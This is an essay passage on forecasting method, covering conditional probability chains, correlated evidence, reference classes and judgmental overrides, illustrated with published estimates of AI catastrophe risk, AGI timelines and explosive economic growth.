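Multiplying probabilities isn't a fallacy in itself. Kahneman and Tversky's builder, who faces ten independent hazards of 10% each, should multiply his chances of avoiding each one, and most planners get into trouble by not doing so. The blogger Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had attacked his estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional. For example, he thought a simulation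 of his brain was unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a world that had got that far would almost certainly have cheap computers.

He conceded that it is very hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to update as much as you would if it happened. His first version, which he later fixed, also had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he noted that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Those businesses have data on each step, which nobody has for advanced AI. A commenter on Kaufman's Facebook post gave a better comparison. The commenter had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled the top forecasters using the method all the time.

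Risk assessors also use conditional steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if someone misuses it. It also tells assessors to look for ways one step makes later ones more likely.

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the catastrophe into six conditional steps, among them that people will be able to build advanced goal-directed systems by 2070 and that some of these will seek power in harmful ways. His figures were

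65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied with a three-step version, to which he assigned 85%, 95% and 95%. These multiply to 77%, and Soares thought even this was a bit low.

The number of steps explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates, because Carlsmith also got about 5% from the three-step version. They disagree about the probabilities of individual steps, such as the one about how hard it will be to build safe systems. Merging steps is a useful check. If the estimate rises a lot, the number of steps was probably keeping it low. The check is imperfect, since someone who has already settled on 5% may steer the shorter version towards it.

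A more recent dispute shows that the same trick can support either side. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and listed five points at which humanity might escape, with chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%. That leaves a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. He said that each figure assumed the earlier escapes had failed, and that the number of controversial steps was a fair reason for scepticism.

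Max Harms, another researcher at the Institute, objected to his taking "the outside view on each step". Harms imagined splitting the next hundred years into single years and giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each, which makes the chance of catastrophe over the century 63%. Someone who knows nothing in particular about the year 2093 has no basis for choosing 99% over 99.99%, yet the result depends on that choice. Harms also names routes to disaster that the five steps leave out, such as people deliberately using a powerful AI to do harm, which the blogger himself put at 8%. I think the blogger is right that conditional steps are legitimate, but his 2.6% covers only one route and shouldn't be treated as the total risk.

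### Several routes through one premise

The opposite mistake is to give many arguments for a conclusion and treat each as a separate chance of being right when they all depend on the same premise.

Suppose there are three routes to explosive growth: copies of ordinary workers, automated research in every field, and AI that designs and runs factories. All three require general cognitive capability, which a forecaster gives a 50% chance. Each also has a requirement of its own, which the forecaster gives a 40% chance, so each route has a 20% chance. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. But general cognitive capability arrives either for all three or for none, so the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or 39%.

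The gap widens as the list grows. With ten such routes, the mistaken figure is 89%, while the correct one is just under 50% and can never exceed 50%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, builds the correction into its models of cyberattacks. An attacker might get into a company's systems by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and must then install malicious code. Where several paths share a step, the researchers calculate that step once instead of combining the totals for whole paths. Where a factor such as the attacker's skill affects several steps, they can add it as a common cause.

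Extra routes to a conclusion support it much more when they can fail separately. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. The study also argued that if it didn't, and could consume the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would have made similar black holes inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, destroying those stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. This argument works even if the theory of evaporation is wrong.

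*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe, in which all six conditions must hold, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough. Soares's conditions still all depend on someone building a system powerful enough to be dangerous. He seems to allow for this, since he puts the chance of catastrophe at 77% and most of his remaining hope comes from AI taking longer than he expects.

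### Turning distrust into a forecast

Undercutting leaves a forecaster with a probability that the base rate fails, which isn't yet a forecast. To get one, weight the two views:

forecast = w × inside view + (1 − w) × base rate,

where w is the probability that the base rate fails. The inside view here is the forecast for a world where the old pattern has broken, and the base rate is the forecast for a world where it has held.

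Ord and his co-authors use the same formula for scientific arguments about risk. Suppose the chance of a disaster is one in a billion if a report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The correction hardly matters when the original estimate is moderate. For example, it might move 10% to 10.001%.

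Such doubts are realistic. One safety argument for an earlier collider had around 30 steps, and all of them had to be right. If each had just a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the argument was trying to rule out. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. (It had relied on the Earth's having survived so far, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't.)

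Suppose one forecaster allows for the common cause of AI's novel features and puts the chance of a break with the old pattern at 0.59. Another multiplies the features' likelihood ratios as if they were independent and gets 0.91. Both agree that the chance of explosive growth is 40% if the old pattern breaks and 2% if it holds. The first forecaster's overall chance of explosive growth is then 0.59 × 40% + 0.41 × 2%, or about 24%, and the second's is 0.91 × 40% + 0.09 × 2%, or about 37%.

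Double counting added 32 points to the weight but only 12 to the forecast, because the added weight is multiplied by the gap between 40% and 2%. The inside view matters more. If the second forecaster kept double counting but cut the inside view from 40% to 20%, the forecast would fall to 18%, lower than the first forecaster's.

The weight and the inside view also have to come from the same assumption about dependence. In the example where each feature has a 50% chance, a forecaster who assumes independence is 97% sure that at least one feature holds, but should give only a 3% chance that all five hold if at least one does. With a common cause, the figures are 70% and 42%. Combining the 97% with the 42% gives a 41% chance of the full scenario, but the correct answer is 3% under independence and 30% with a common cause. People can easily make this mistake in conversation when they list many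 differences to dismiss the record and then tell a single connected story about what will happen instead.

Some forecasts skip the base rate. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes in 2021, Karnofsky gave a two-thirds chance that this century would bring AI able to do something like automating science and technology. If it did, he thought there was at least a 50% chance of a world soon run by digital people, misaligned AI or something equally strange. Multiplying the two gives at least a one-third chance of such a world. Leaving out the second term of the formula does little harm, since such a world is very unlikely without such AI.

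### When nobody trusts an inside view

A forecaster may be fairly sure that a base rate fails but have no idea what to replace it with. Ord and colleagues faced this problem with the collider, and wrote that "we really have very little idea" how likely a disaster would be if the safety arguments were wrong.

Distrusting a base rate isn't a reason to default to 50%. In *Donald Trump has a 20 percent chance of becoming president* (2016), Silver considered the view that precedent didn't apply to Trump, and said it wasn't clear where that leads. If "unpredictable" meant that Trump had an even chance of beating Hillary Clinton, people who believed it could make a very profitable bet. (Trump did win, though one result can't settle whether 20% was too low.) The 50% figure also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. A forecaster who gives explosive growth 50% out of ignorance could just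 as well give 50% to stagnation and 50% to collapse, and these can't all be right.

A more honest forecast would be a range. If the weight is 0.59 and the inside view could be anything from 0 to 100%, the forecast lies between 0.8% and about 60%. Murray and colleagues mention formal methods for carrying such ranges through a calculation, although the methods can need a lot of computing power. This range is too wide to be much use, so an argument about the inside view has to narrow it. If a forecaster can defend even a loose range of 5% to 50% for the inside view, the forecast narrows to between about 4% and 30%.

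When making a decision, it can be enough to ask how high the inside-view probability would have to be to change your choice. Ord and colleagues did this for the collider. Suppose people would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety arguments are wrong. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the collider is acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given that the arguments are wrong, is below 0.15%. They couldn't say what that chance was, but they thought it overconfident to assume it was that low without a further argument.

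A planner can do the same for AI. Suppose a government would prepare for explosive growth if its chance were above 10%. To justify preparing, the inside-view estimate would have to be at least 16% with the first forecaster's weight of 0.59, or at least 11% with the double-counted weight of 0.91. A planner whose inside-view estimate is around 30% should prepare in either case, and so needn't settle how many separate reasons the five features contain. A planner whose estimate is about 13% does need to settle this, because double counting would change the decision.

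## Whether the base rates are independent of one another

A planner who weighs an inside view against a base rate also needs to know how much evidence the base rate contains. People who trust base rates tend to point out that income per person in the richest countries kept growing at about 2% a year after electricity arrived, then after computers, and then after the internet. Together these precedents sound stronger than any one of them, but they could all mislead a forecaster in the same way, as the five features could.

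### Three precedents from one economy

Electricity, computers and the internet all spread through the same rich economies within about 140 years, and people with the same kind of brain invented and adopted them. They also built on one another, since computers need electricity and the internet is made of computers. By the formula for correlated sources, three precedents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, and at 0.8 they provide as much as about 1.15.

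How much this overlap matters depends on whether AI shares what the precedents have in common. AI is entering the same economy, with the same firms and regulators, so the pace at which earlier technologies spread is still a fair guide, even if the three precedents count as only one independent case. The growth record is a weaker guide, because people did the research behind all three and AI might take it over. Adding television, plastics and jet engines wouldn't make it a better guide, because people did the research behind those too.

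The way a forecaster counts precedents can change the answer tenfold. In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected base rates for disasters caused by superhuman AI. One of them was the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction. No invention has, but a forecast of exactly zero would be foolish after a limited number of cases. Freitas-Groff therefore used a standard starting assumption, equivalent to having already seen half a disaster in one trial. After n harmless inventions, the estimate is

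0.5 / (n + 1).

Counting the threatening inventions one by one gave 0.61%, and grouping them into categories gave 6.33%. Those figures imply about 81 inventions and about 7 categories. Both come from the same history, but counting one by one treats each invention as a separate test of whether people survive what they invent. If many of the inventions posed the same kind of danger, there were far fewer than 81 separate tests.

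### The choice of class

The choice of class makes an even bigger difference. The table gives some of Freitas-Groff's weighted averages for the chance of human extinction over 50 years.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Species wiped out when a much more capable species arose | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% |
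| Asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and similar threats | 0.005% |

Depending on how Freitas-Groff combined the classes, the prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than thousandfold difference. Switching from an ordinary average to a geometric one, which gives less weight to extreme values, cut one estimate from 6.7% to 0.5%. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would end up controlling varied less, from 5% to 60%.

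Hanson used economic history, the usual source of reassuring base rates, to predict an enormous acceleration. His essay in IEEE Spectrum divides history by era rather than by invention. The human population doubled about every quarter of a million years while people lived by hunting and gathering. Farmers doubled their numbers some 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles about 60 times as fast as the farming population did. Fire, writing, computers and plastics each arrived within an era and did not change its growth rate.

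If the next jump is as large as the last two, an economy that doubles every 15 years will start doubling every three weeks to three months. Hanson gives a week to a month, which is faster than his own multiples imply. The hunting era lasted about nine doublings and the farming era seven, and the industrial era had already gone through ten by 2008, so a new era seemed overdue. Hanson also considered a more speculative era, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. By that comparison, the next transition would come around 2075.

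This forecast doesn't contradict the record of steady growth since 1950. The chance that any one invention starts a new era is tiny, because thousands of inventions haven't started one, but the chance that some new era begins within a century could be considerable. Applying this to AI requires deciding whether AI is more like the computer or more like farming, and growth figures can't settle that. Hanson chooses farming because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace or greatly improve human labour would affect nearly everything. This is a causal argument, and it assumes machines with general cognitive capability. The best-known outside view of a coming acceleration therefore relies on an inside view to place AI in its reference class.

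It also rests on two jumps, or three or four if you trust the estimates for earlier eras. Yudkowsky objected that nobody should be able to say from such evidence that the next doubling time will be between a month and a year. He admitted that this was awkward to argue, since "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious move in any debate.

### A prior for something that has never happened

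Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to be more systematic about a different question, when AGI will arrive. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI yet.

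The mathematician Laplace's rule of succession handles cases like this. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). By 2020 AI researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gives 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by the end of 2036. The trouble is that the rule starts by assuming a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which would have been absurd in 1956. Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower figure, 1/X, which he took from reference classes. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success within the next k years after n years of failure works out as

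k / (X + n + k − 1).

With X = 300, n = 64 and k = 16, the probability is 16/379, or about 4%. The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries isn't surprised to still be waiting.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
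| Big technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 8% |
| Notable unsolved conjectures in mathematics | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson found the first class the most informative and the conjectures the least, even though the data on conjectures were the best. He also measured effort in researchers or computing power instead of years. Both were growing fast, so the same 16 years contained more "tries", and the central estimate rose from 4% to 8% with researchers and 15% with computing power. His overall figure was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

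He thought each of these classes gave weak evidence and hoped that together they would narrow the estimate. They can do so only to the extent that their errors are independent, but all of them, by design, ignore how close AI had come to human ability, which is a large omission. Forecasters who did consider this had moved their predicted dates much earlier by the start of 2026. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power then centred on the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts had a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous survey.

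Sarma and colleagues say that this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal, though they say all the methods have significant limitations. But the methods aren't very independent. The experts, the traders and the people who build the models had all seen the same AI systems come out, so a shift in all three is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Reference class tennis

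Yudkowsky calls it "reference class tennis" when people answer each other with rival reference classes. In Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), the dispute is over the "Singularity", by which he means an explosion of machine intelligence. A contributor to the forum Less Wrong had classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Hanson classed it with farming and industry, and Kurzweil with Moore's law. Yudkowsky wrote that, if he had to choose, he would class it with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and conclude that anyone who expects things to carry on as before will look hopelessly conservative. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it was just like their examples and not like anyone else's.

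Yudkowsky accepts base rates for ordinary forecasts. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had with earlier essays. He compares each essay to a ball drawn from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The method works because the next essay resembles the earlier ones about as closely as they resemble one another. Self-improving AI doesn't resemble farming that closely, and farming doesn't much resemble the origin of life. Yudkowsky adds in his paper on the intelligence explosion that when everyone has a different "obvious" reference class, it is a good sign that the gap between the new case and past ones is too large.

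By that standard, some base rates for AI are much better than others. A hospital considering an AI system can look to its earlier purchases of computers and scanners, which are quite similar to the new purchase and to each other. We have no similar past cases for a world in which machines do most of the research.

Hanson had anticipated this sort of objection in a 2008 blog post, where he warned that people go on preferring the inside view even after they learn that the outside view works better, because it lets them show off what they know. He said they usually justify this by calling the current case exceptional, as they did during the dotcom boom, so readers should "expect to hear excuses" about why the next growth transition is an exception too. Yudkowsky complained that this made every counterargument look like vanity. In the comments on the 2010 post, Hanson replied that he had spent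 more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and could hardly be accused of trying to stop the conversation.

He also gave a better account of the difference between the two views, writing that they lie on a continuum. Outside views use surface features already known to be useful, such as population or output, while inside views use internal ideas and longer chains of inference. So he asked how well "intelligence" and "self-improving" had predicted other things. It's a fair question, and people can partly answer it for AI, for instance by checking whether scores on one set of tests predict scores on another. Nobody has checked how well either idea predicts economic growth.

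Hanson's warning also applies to his own forecast. If someone takes the growth record since 1950 as the obvious reference class, the new era he forecasts is the exception.

Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them shows which one a high or low estimate relies on. High estimates of extinction risk, for example, rely on what humans have done to other animals. This is a sound use of reference classes, although it helps more to locate a disagreement than to settle it.

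### Worldviews that are wrong all at once

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence and predictions that reinforce one another and "form a tight bundle". They therefore think that if their own worldview is wrong, it is more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong.

People who distrust the base rates are in effect saying that the base rates' errors are correlated. The examples of slow clinical trials, cautious doctors and factories that took forty years to adapt to electricity all assume outside limits that better AI can't remove. If that assumption is false, all three fail together, so they are not the three separate supports that a reader may take them for.

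This affects how to combine the two camps. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of two worldviews, one implying growth of 2% a year and the other 30%. The average is 16%, which neither worldview predicts. The forecaster should plan for both 2% and 30%, and shift most of the weight to one worldview as soon as early signs favor it.

The parts of the bundle may depend on one another less than they suggest, though. They also say that their economic and safety cases rest on largely different arguments, and that it is coherent to accept one without the other. The economic case is that greater capability doesn't overcome the barriers to adoption. The safety case is that people can keep control of AI systems even without giving them the right goals, and that keeping control isn't especially hard. Adoption could then be faster than they expect without making AI any harder to control.

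### Exceptions that nothing could refute

The anonymous 2026 essay *But AI is Different* criticises the other camp's bundle of claims because no evidence seems able to count against it. It describes three arguments that sceptics make from experience. People have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so they can control AI. Humans and chimpanzees don't pursue any single goal strictly, so there is little reason to expect AI to. Firms aren't firing their programmers to buy computing power, so recursive improvement isn't under way. The other camp answers each argument by saying that AI is different, because a sufficiently intelligent system would get around obstacles in ways we can't foresee.

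According to the writer, people protect this answer by placing superintelligence outside any sample of past cases, assuming that enough intelligence can overcome any bottleneck, and describing the system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way the argument requires. No observation can change a belief protected this way, so people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or 50%.

The objection succeeds against claims of that kind. If a forecaster would expect the same evidence whether or not the exception is real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the evidence can't support the exception any more than it can refute it. But many claims about the five features can fail. For example, better measurements could push Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the AI research loop above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, or further below it. (The same estimate suggests that the essay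 goes too far in denying any recursive improvement in current systems.)

A reader's comment on the essay separates two questions that the phrase "AI is different" combines: how fast AI will spread through the economy, and whether it will be able to do all human mental work. The history of technology is good evidence about the first question but poor evidence about the second, because there was never a clear way for electricity, television or the telephone to do all human mental work, and there is one for AI. *ai is not normal technology* similarly argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. So the electrification of factories is a reason to expect a delay after capable systems arrive, but not a reason to doubt that such systems will arrive.

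Even with the reader's distinction, the essay's complaint about "enough intelligence" still applies to diffusion. Someone who thinks capable AI will also spread quickly needs to say which delays it would shorten and how, as Alexander tried to do for self-driving cars.

A comment signed by an AI agent called Luci argues that putting something unprecedented into a reference class takes as much unsupported judgment as taking it out, so the essay should lead to wide uncertainty, not low estimates of risk. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks coerced populations are an obvious comparison for AI.

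Narayanan and Kapoor's position is partly protected from evidence in the same way. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's sympathy for their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. But fast, deep adoption in hospitals or law firms would count heavily against them. They also plan to track when AI agents cross important thresholds of ability, and they accept that their claims about outside barriers will then come under much more strain.

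### How well people judge exceptions

People have long overruled statistical forecasts, and researchers have checked how well they do it. The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the best case for overruling in 1954. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be silly to stick with the formula.

Later tests gave clinicians little reason to take the example as permission to trust their own judgment. In 1984 the psychologists Leli and Filskov compared a formula for detecting progressive brain damage from test scores with experienced clinicians who had the same scores. The formula was right about 83% of new cases and the clinicians about 58%. When the clinicians could also see the formula's answer, they reached 75%, so they would have done better to copy it every time. In 2000 William Grove and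 colleagues compared clinicians with formulas or other mechanical rules across 136 studies. The rules did clearly better in 63 of them, the clinicians did clearly better in 8, and the rest were about even. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians, left to themselves, find too many exceptions.

A broken leg is an unusually good exception. Somebody has already seen the injury, and everyone knows what it does to an evening out.

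*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports a larger test, covering more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four British-based companies where staff could adjust the figures their software produced. Staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at a food company. The adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, excluding a retailer whose staff were estimating how much stock to hold rather than forecasting sales.

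That modest gain combined some very good adjustments with some very bad ones. In more than a third of the upward adjustments, the forecaster raised a figure that was already too high. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, probably because people dared to make a big change only when they had solid information about a coming event. The fuller journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), reports that small adjustments often made forecasts worse.

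At one of the companies, the forecasters never used sales data more than three years old, because "back then the trends were different". There was no sign that they had tested this claim, and acting on it deprived the software of data it needed. People make the same claim about AI and the economic record.

### A starting probability for a claimed exception

Fewer than two thirds of the companies' upward adjustments went in the right direction, even though those forecasters knew their products and soon found out whether they were right. Forecasters of advanced AI have no such feedback. Unless they can point to something like a broken leg, about 60% is a generous upper limit on the chance that an exception is real, before they consider the particular reasons for it.

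Freitas-Groff reached a lower figure by estimating how often a major invention turns out to be transformative. The estimates ran from 1.25% to 17.8%, depending on which inventions count, with a weighted average of about 14%. That average is a reasonable starting weight for the inside view on growth, where the claim is that AI will change the pattern itself. In the earlier example of explosive growth, the inside view was 40% and the base rate was 2%. A weight of 14% on the inside view gives a forecast of about 7%, and a weight of 60% gives about 25%.

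Both limits come from reference classes, so a defender of the exception can question them in the same way. Monthly sales of cleaning products are the kind of repeated draw from a single process that Yudkowsky had in mind, so they show how often people wrongly believe that a stable process has changed. They are weaker evidence about a case where someone can name what the process depended on and point to it changing. Inventions are a better comparison, but people made all of them, so the 14% could be too low for the same reason that the growth record could mislead.

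To move off the starting figure, forecasters need to ask how closely each feature resembles a broken leg. We can already see that AI systems are copyable and opaque, but the effect of either feature on economic growth is much less well known than the effect of a broken leg on walking. Forecasters haven't yet observed self-sustaining acceleration or the automation of invention in every field.
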